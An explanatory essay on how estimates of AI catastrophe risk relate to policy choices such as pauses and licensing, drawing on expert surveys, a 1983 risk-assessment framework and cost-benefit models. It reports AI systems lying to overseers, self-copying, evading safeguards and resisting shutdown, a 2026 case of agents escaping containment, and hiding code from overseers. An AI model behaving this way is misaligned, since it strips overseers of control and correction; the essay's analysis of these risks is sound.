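# Disagreement about how large AI risk is and disagreement about what to do about it

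## Two different questions about AI risk

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence usually conflate two disputes. One is about the size of the risk: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how bad it would be and how soon it could come. The other is about what governments or companies should do. Public statements from 2025 and 2026 show that a person's position on one often doesn't predict their position on the other. Someone can give high odds of disaster without wanting development stopped, or oppose a ban without thinking the danger is small.

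Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give similar odds of disaster from AI. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Amodei in 2025 spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These events differ somewhat, since things can go very badly without everyone dying. In October 2025 Hinton signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, as reported in The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it, according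 to the text reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Three months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei took nearly the opposite position. He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), far above Hinton's one in five or ten. Yet Yampolskiy also wants nobody to build general superintelligence, and in interviews in 2025 he urged developers to keep to narrow tools instead. Both men would support a ban while it lasted, but they might disagree about whether to lift it, because Yampolskiy has long argued that no one can control a superintelligence and so has little reason to expect that anyone will ever meet the safety condition.

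### Risk magnitude and policy response

How large AI risk is is a descriptive question about what will happen, or what would happen under given circumstances, and a person could answer it without preferring any outcome. Deciding what to do about the risk is a practical matter of which measure to adopt, who should impose it, and who would bear what burdens. That decision requires a view of the risk, but also of whether the measure would work, whether rivals would comply, and what the world would lose by adopting it.

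In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to pausing AI development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His objection doesn't depend on the odds of an AI catastrophe being low. It depends on his prediction of what China would do and his view that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". A higher estimate of the risk, say 20% instead of 10%, wouldn't change his mind unless it also changed what he thought of losing the race.

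Being alarmed about AI also does not commit anyone to a particular remedy. In the same report, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states while its leaders were warning of loss of control. Bores took this as a sign of bad faith. It could also be a real disagreement about audits, and the warnings alone are not enough to tell which.

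People discussing the size of AI risk often use "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In practice, some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A figure therefore means little unless the speaker specifies the event and the time span, and many of the figures people cite lack a time span. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend), specified both in September 2026 when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

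Even a well-specified estimate of AI risk doesn't settle how much risk is too much. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. How much risk people will tolerate depends on their values and the alternatives, so it is part of the practical question of what to do.

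### An older version of the distinction

Public health officials in the United States ran into the same difficulty decades ago. During the 1970s federal agencies began regulating chemicals that might cause cancer, and many of their decisions led to bitter controversy, including those on saccharin, nitrites in food, asbestos, and formaldehyde in home insulation. The evidence of harm was clear for a few substances, such as asbestos, but thin and indirect for many more. Scientists, industry and public-interest groups also criticized the agencies' methods of estimating risk themselves. Congress ordered a study, and one proposal under discussion was to take risk estimation away from the agencies that wrote the rules.

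The outcome was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), written by a committee led by Reuel Stallones of the University of Texas. The committee defined risk assessment as using factual evidence to describe the health effects of exposure to hazardous materials and situations. It defined risk management as weighing policy alternatives and choosing a regulatory action, which involves combining the risk assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns.

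A full assessment has four steps. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes a given health effect (hazard identification), how the probability of the effect varies with exposure (dose-response assessment), and how much exposure people have, before or after controls (exposure assessment). They then describe the overall risk and its uncertainties (risk characterization). None of these steps determines whether an agency should ban the chemical, label it or leave it alone.

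The committee insisted on the line because it traced at least some of the controversy to confusion between two sorts of judgement. Assessors with incomplete data have to make choices, such as which mathematical model to use to infer the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write them down, so that critics could tell them apart from judgements about cost or politics. An agency would then find it harder to hide that it had reported a low risk because it disliked the expense of regulation.

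The committee also rejected a proposal to move assessment into a separate organisation, a decision that matters as much for the AI debate. It argued that the move would add nothing to what scientists knew, and that assessors and regulators needed to talk to each other. It also warned that even much better assessments would not end the controversy over regulation, since assessment is only one part of a decision. D. Warner North, a committee member, recalled in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that most of the recommendations dealt with process, such as having agencies publish written assessments before they regulate and submit them to outside scientists for review. The US Environmental Protection Agency endorsed the distinction for its own use in 1984, according to EPA (2015).

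The distinction also applies to AI, but only loosely. A toxicologist can draw a dose-response curve using animal tests and data on exposed workers. There is no comparable series of past AI catastrophes to work from, so estimates of AI risk depend far more on judgement.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it "without more robust alignment", as quoted by Axios. His forecast assumes that a particular safeguard is missing. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% appears to be a forecast for the world he expects, including whatever companies and governments do in the meantime. Two experts with identical views of the technology could therefore give different odds because one has more faith in regulators. Assessors using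 the 1983 scheme could likewise measure exposure with or without controls, but they would know which they had done. People who quote a p(doom) seldom state which policies they are assuming.

### The catastrophes and the remedies in dispute

The feared outcomes fall roughly into two kinds. In misuse, people do the harm and AI makes it easier, for example by helping them design a biological weapon, launch a devastating cyberattack or cripple a power grid. In loss of control, the AI system itself acts against the wishes of those in charge of it. Axios says a system with enough autonomy might lie to its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist being shut down. The weapons may be the same in both cases. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really wipe out humanity?"), by the Chinese journalist 董, reports Hinton's warning that AI systems might themselves launch cyberattacks or design viruses, and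 his conclusion that developers must work out how to make systems that do not want to.

Experts can agree that an incident happened and still disagree about what kind of problem it was. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their containment environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. To many people this looked like an early case of lost control. According to 董, Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, blamed that summer's breakouts on weak containment and saw no inner drive towards autonomy in the systems. Better security engineering would solve much of the problem if Gomez is right, but the case for slowing down is stronger if he is wrong.

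Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. Recursive self-improvement has made the dispute urgent. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes it as a stage at which AI systems could design and train the next generation of AI with little human involvement. People worry that each generation will speed up work on the next until humans can no longer understand or contain what they are making. Parts of this process are already in place. Anthropic said in a statement covered by Semafor that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and proposes research directions.

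Three remedies attract most of the controversy:

- Restrictions on open-weight models would limit the release of models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
- Licensing would forbid developers to train or release certain models without prior approval from an authority.
- A pause would halt the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition, while the milder version, called pacing or a slowdown, would hold development below its possible speed without stopping it.

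### From the 2023 letters to the autumn of 2026

Two documents from the spring of 2023 illustrate the difference between the two questions. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, were asking for a specific remedy, whatever they thought about how large the risk was.

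The extinction statement followed on 30 May. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei also signed, and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories. TechYes reported that the organisers kept the text to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. They managed this by naming a priority without proposing any measures. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter, which would have held back their companies.

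Both texts were prompted by systems that are now long out of date. The present round of the debate began in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described how the heads of the leading laboratories moved in July towards rules resembling certification, which critics feared would entrench the biggest companies. At the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of those laboratories asked Washington to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

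Warnings and proposals about AI appeared almost daily in September. On the 3rd, state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI safety laws called reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". They warned that much digital infrastructure would be at risk if researchers could not keep their models from going rogue (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). On the 6th, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

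Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger backed him publicly with the estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The descriptive question of how large the risk is reached a mass audience almost on its own. Fortune (2026) followed its account of the warnings with the question "So what do we do about it?" Christiano joined OpenAI's board on the 9th. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to become safe along the way, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

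On 12 September, eight months after arguing that a slowdown could not hold, Amodei called for a global one in a new essay, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He also called for independent auditors to check companies' safety standards. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace. Amodei also warned that the internet might fall to swarms of rogue agents in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. How soon a danger could arrive is part of its magnitude, so this should not be treated as a change of policy with the estimate of risk held fixed. But a shorter timetable does not solve the problem he had raised in January, that some countries would simply carry on.

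President Trump came out strongly against the calls for regulation on 14 September, 董 reported. Experts also disagreed about how large the risk was. On 1 October Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Two days later, Irving (2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

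## What experts disagree about when they estimate the risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from roughly zero to 99.99%. To make such an estimate, a forecaster needs at least a rough idea of how soon very capable AI will exist, whether it would escape human control, and whether companies, governments or other AI systems would catch the failure before it became irreversible. There is little evidence on any of these questions, so the forecaster also has to decide what to believe by default, and whether those predicting disaster or those predicting safety have to prove their case.

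### A gap of more than a hundredfold

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work together to find out why, a method known as adversarial collaboration. The worried participants were all specialists in the field, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's median answer was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

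Long discussion barely changed either side's mind. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. They estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. So an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 may change fewer settled opinions than one might expect, although some experts, including Christiano, did become more worried that year.

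The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity. So part of the original disagreement was about how fast things could go wrong. But the institute had also widened the event to include a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, so the longer period doesn't fully explain why the estimates were closer.

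Some arithmetic helps to locate the gap. For catastrophes that begin with a loss of control, one can write the estimate as a product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(very capable AI by 2100) × P(it escapes control, if it exists) × P(nobody stops it in time, if it escapes)

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. Suppose each put the probability at 90%. The other two factors would then have to multiply to about 22% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. If the gap were split evenly between those factors, a worried participant would give each about 47% and a sceptic a little under 4%. A thirteenfold disagreement about each factor would produce a gap of nearly 170 times in the final figure. These inputs are only an illustration, and real answers about the two factors would be linked, because someone who expects AI systems to deceive their overseers has a reason to raise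 both.

### How soon very capable AI could arrive

The date when very capable AI arrives matters little to a risk forecast for 2100 if everyone expects it by then, but it matters a great deal to a forecast for the next ten years. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) restated Hubinger's ten-year estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, shortening the period by about six years. A reader who accepted that version would think Hubinger was far more alarmed about the immediate future than the original estimate supports.

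Older surveys show that many experts' forecasts of AI progress were not firm. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two questions describe nearly the same event. In the group's 2022 survey the first date had been 2060, so it moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT became popular.

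*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a later and smaller survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce it.

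That position has become harder to hold. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* ("The age of AI developing AI"), described a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki. At Anthropic, the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The researchers thought that within two years AI could take over most complex AI research projects that now take people months. They feared an "intelligence explosion", in which years of technical progress happen in months. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the same warning.

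The share of tasks that AI can automate doesn't measure the share of the difficulty it has overcome, and the last tasks to be automated may limit the pace of progress. Even someone who accepts the forecast of fast progress needs a further argument to conclude that it would lead to disaster. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argued that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what recursive self-improvement would probably lead to.

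Forecasters have a mixed record so far on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one round, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. New models soon made these forecasts look much too low, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Participants in a different exercise did better, with combined forecasts for 2025 that were about right on benchmarks but too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

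In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters, but in this round superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Expecting AI to improve quickly is consistent with thinking that it will very probably not kill everyone.

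### Whether AI would escape control

Field found that the answers clustered around two pictures of what advanced AI would be. In one, AI is a controllable tool: it has no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, it is an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

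| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups differ little on whether AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation, but much more on whether people will be able to turn them off. Quite a few academics and engineers seem to expect that AI systems will resist shutdown in some sense and that people will still manage to turn them off. If so, evidence that a model tried to avoid shutdown would not persuade them of much unless the model succeeded against a serious attempt to stop it.

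But these averages come from very small groups. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. People from the same programme may well share arguments they learned together.

Field also tested whether respondents knew the concepts safety researchers use. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. According to the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives a lower figure for familiarity, with only 21% having heard of it. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field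 suggested that explaining the basic ideas better would help.

That may be right, but the correlation would look the same if people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it. The worried respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. And the participants in the 2023 collaboration spent weeks on one another's arguments and still disagreed, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

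### Whether anyone would catch the failure

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break experts' arguments in Lex Fridman podcast interviews into premises. They then sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the risk even though both regard human extinction as unacceptable and they agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun argues that developers will build AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go, as engineers have done with earlier technologies. If a hostile system tries to manipulate people, he expects each of them to have a personal AI assistant at least as clever, which will block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects advances to spread through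 the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy denies that people would get the chance to learn from a serious failure, because they could not recover from extinction as they can from an ordinary security breach. He argues that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, out of its overseers' sight.

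LeCun's assistants would help only if they kept serving their owners, and Yampolskiy thinks that kind of control is impossible to guarantee. The two steps of the calculation therefore depend on each other here. People who trust the assistants will also expect someone to catch a rogue system, while those who don't will see billions of assistants as part of the problem.

Government oversight is another possible safeguard, but few specialists seem to trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and reported that most thought AI governance was failing. They disagreed sharply about how many actors would need oversight. 46% expected that only a few actors would still be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability, and hardly anyone chose a position in between. CFR attributed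 this split to a disagreement over whether better AI will keep requiring ever larger amounts of data and computing power. A regulator could hope to watch a handful of companies, but would have much less chance with dozens of developers in different countries. Experts' views on how much data and computing power AI will need can therefore affect their forecasts of whether institutions will work.

### Who has to prove the case

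In the 2023 collaboration, both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the prediction that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a century because of a new technology. The worried participants found it at least as strange to assume that people would go on living safely alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. Because there is little direct evidence either way, each person's estimate depends heavily on which assumption they start from.

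Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. Both could be right, since people manage plenty of dangers without a guarantee. Their conclusions conflict only once someone specifies how much assurance is enough, which depends partly on how much risk that person will tolerate. An apparent dispute about the technology can therefore be partly a dispute about policy.

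Koçak and colleagues found that moral disagreement explained little of the argument over existential risk. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different guests and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The share was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The contradictions over existential risk came mainly from differences in causal beliefs and forecasts. Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about relationships, where guests might agree that an artificial companion makes people feel less lonely but dispute whether that counts as real connection.

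This is encouraging because evidence can in principle settle a causal question. A weakness of the method is that language models had to infer the premises speakers left unstated, including more than 40% of the evaluative ones, a larger share than for any other type. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The guests on one podcast are also an unusual sample of experts, and the researchers analysed what people said in public, which may differ from what convinced them. The finding doesn't extend to disagreement about remedies, which also depends on values.

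### What the surveys of researchers measure

Many headlines about AI and extinction come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those who answered gave 5% or more, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to about 16%.

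AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, a narrower version of the question, in which humans' inability to control advanced AI had to cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%. If both groups held coherent views, this median could not be higher than the one for the broader question, because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. A third group, asked only about the next hundred years, also gave a median of 5%. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys are therefore weak evidence of whether experts have become more or less worried.

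Critics objected to the questions as well as the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part because many questions were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven took part. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high. They could also be too low, if the people most alarmed had already left ordinary AI research to work on safety. We can't tell which from the response rate alone.

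In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. The researchers worked in more than 90 countries, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team did not ask for the odds of a catastrophe because it argued that such requests hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. It sorted the replies by hand and found that only 3% gave priority to existential risks. When it published its analysis in March 2026, the team valued the answers as a record of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

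The 3% and the 5% median measure different things, so the first does not refute the second. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name disinformation as the greatest worry, because it is happening now or seems easier to do something about. The London survey allowed only one answer, so it did not record lesser worries. It is good evidence that existential risk does not dominate most researchers' concerns, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the probability they would give if pressed. Its fieldwork also came two years before the breakouts and warnings of 2026.

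More recent surveys have mostly gone to narrower groups. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The high estimate is unsurprising because the organisers had invited leading figures in work on existential risk, and one critic complained that attendees had also received reading that promoted the danger of an AI takeover. The difference between this 25% and the 5% from 2023 therefore doesn't show that expert opinion had grown five times as pessimistic.

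In June 2026 researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland published the results of a larger exercise with 272 specialists from 37 countries. They ranked AI risks by urgency and considered who was most vulnerable and who should be responsible for dealing with the risks, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Such a ranking helps set priorities, but like the London survey, it can't be converted into a probability.

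Shendruk concluded that p(doom) figures have no data behind them and distract from what AI companies are doing. The figures still indicate whether a person considers the danger remote or serious, but they are poor evidence for anything more precise, such as whether the risk is 5% or 10%. Whether they should guide policy is a separate question.

### Whether risk estimates predict policy preferences

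The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives some reason to doubt that people's estimates of the risk determine which remedy they choose. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current speed. Half of the researchers saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, so if the groups answering each question were alike, a good many of the people who gave such estimates did not want progress to slow.

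The London researchers leaned more towards caution. Four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). Since only 3% put existential risks first, most of the cautious researchers must have had other worries, such as misuse or the effect on jobs. The number of people who want slower development therefore can't be used to measure how many fear extinction.

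Field came closest to linking the two questions, by asking respondents when AGI should be built: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, with an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. More generally, people who thought catastrophic risks were overstated wanted AGI sooner.

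Beliefs about risk and preferences about pace are linked in this small sample, but the link may be weak. Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which influences which, since someone eager for AGI may find the off switch more convincing for that reason. And people who want AGI to come later may still disagree about licensing, open-weight models or a legally enforced pause.

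Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority of researchers favored slowing or stopping AI progress, whereas 35% preferred slower progress in 2023. Opinion may have changed markedly, which would not be surprising after the events of the summer, but without the survey's sample size, recruitment method and exact wording, the comparison is only suggestive. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two remedies that many people distinguish. The result shows what these researchers wanted, but it can't by itself show that a higher estimate of the risk was the reason.

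The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners with support from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, according to the think tank's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Respondents compared the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the highest probability at which they would still push to maintain American leadership in AI. The think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability at or above that threshold. They answered before the cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control later the same year.

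Asking for a threshold is better than asking only for a probability, because two people who both say 10% may tolerate very different levels of risk. But the respondents were security specialists, and few are likely to have built AI models. The 61% figure also doesn't show what they would do once the threshold had been crossed. One might want a treaty with China, another might want stricter testing at home, and a third might conclude that the United States should lead anyway because a Chinese lead would be worse.

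None of these studies compares each expert's probability of catastrophe with that expert's view of particular measures, so they cannot show how well one predicts the other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey that would come close to this by asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods would best address each one. It predicts that the answers would currently be contradictory, with no clear majority, but might also reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries.

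## How a risk estimate leads to a policy choice

A simple cost-benefit comparison shows how a risk estimate affects the choice of policy, and how two people can agree about the risk but disagree about the policy, or the other way round.

### The threshold probability

On the simplest account, a measure is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that chance the measure would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the measure. The left side is the expected loss that the measure prevents. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold probability, above which the measure is worth its cost:

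p* = C / (r × L)

Only the ratio of C to L matters, so people can use the formula without assigning a monetary value to humanity, as long as they decide how the cost of the measure compares with the loss of humanity.

The figures for the two measures below are invented for illustration. One person holds the median view of the worried forecasters in the 2023 collaboration, 20%, and the other holds the median view of the sceptical forecasters, 0.12%.

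| Measure | C/L | r | Threshold p* | Person at 20% | Person at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report serious incidents | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.02% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Long pause | 0.02 | 0.3 | 6.7% | Accepts | Rejects |

Even by the sceptic's estimate, the reporting duty prevents an expected loss six times its cost. But the sceptic would reject the pause even if it were certain to remove all of the danger, because the pause costs 2% of L and the whole risk is 0.12% of L. The worried person would support the pause as long as it was expected to remove more than a tenth of the risk.

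A disagreement about p therefore matters only for measures whose thresholds lie between the two estimates.

### The same estimate, opposite choices

Suppose two people both estimate the risk at 20%. One expects the pause to remove 30% of the risk, bringing it down to 14%. The other expects a less careful rival to use the time to take the lead, so that r is −0.05 and the risk rises to 21%. The second person would reject the pause at any value of p, even if it had no other drawbacks. Persuading them that AI is more dangerous would strengthen their opposition, because they would expect the pause to add 5% of a larger risk.

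Some critics of restrictions hold a view like this. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), though they left the argument for a later essay. Bessent's objection to a pause is slightly different. He feared a Chinese lead in itself, which belongs in C, the cost of the measure, regardless of any effect on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

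A measure's effectiveness can matter as much as the probability of disaster, even when nobody thinks the measure would backfire. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) started with the value US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of a 1% extinction risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Even without counting future generations, the best policy under these assumptions was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

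In this model, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the risk stays at 1% but the spending is one-fifth as effective. So a person who opposes a large safety budget may doubt the danger or may doubt that money can reduce it, and we can't tell which from their opposition alone. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best amount was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP a year in about two-thirds.

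Some policy choices hardly depend on the probability of catastrophe. If two measures cost the same, the better one is whichever removes more of the risk, however large the risk is. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI company that wants to give more of its computing power to safety research. It can take the power from its customers or from the research that makes its models more capable. In the baseline case, taking it from customers is cheaper if they would receive more than 63.5% of the company's computing power once the company stopped advancing the frontier. This threshold was the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75% or 25%, so two people who disagreed that much about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

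In the same model, r depends on the starting risk, whereas the simple formula treats it as a fixed property of the measure. One programme of safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or by about a third. When the starting chance was 25%, the same programme lowered it to 14%, or by 44%. If catastrophe is very likely, people have to remove a great deal of danger before the probability falls much.

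### Timing and the value of waiting

The formula doesn't include timing, which can change whether a policy is worth its cost. Suppose an inspection system has the same cost and effect as the pause above but takes four years to build. One person puts the total risk at 20% and thinks 15 percentage points of it fall within those four years. The system could reduce only the remaining 5 points, so it would prevent 1.5% of L, which is less than its cost of 2%. Another person puts the total risk at only 10% but expects all of it after the system is built. By that estimate, the system prevents 3% of L and is worth building. The person with the higher risk estimate therefore rejects the system and would prefer a policy that works immediately.

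Long preparation times also force early decisions. A government that needs four years to train inspectors must decide within a year if the danger might arrive in five, but it can study the problem for decades if the danger is thirty years away. Two officials who both put the risk at 20% by 2100 could expect the danger at different times, and so disagree about whether this year's budget should pay for inspectors.

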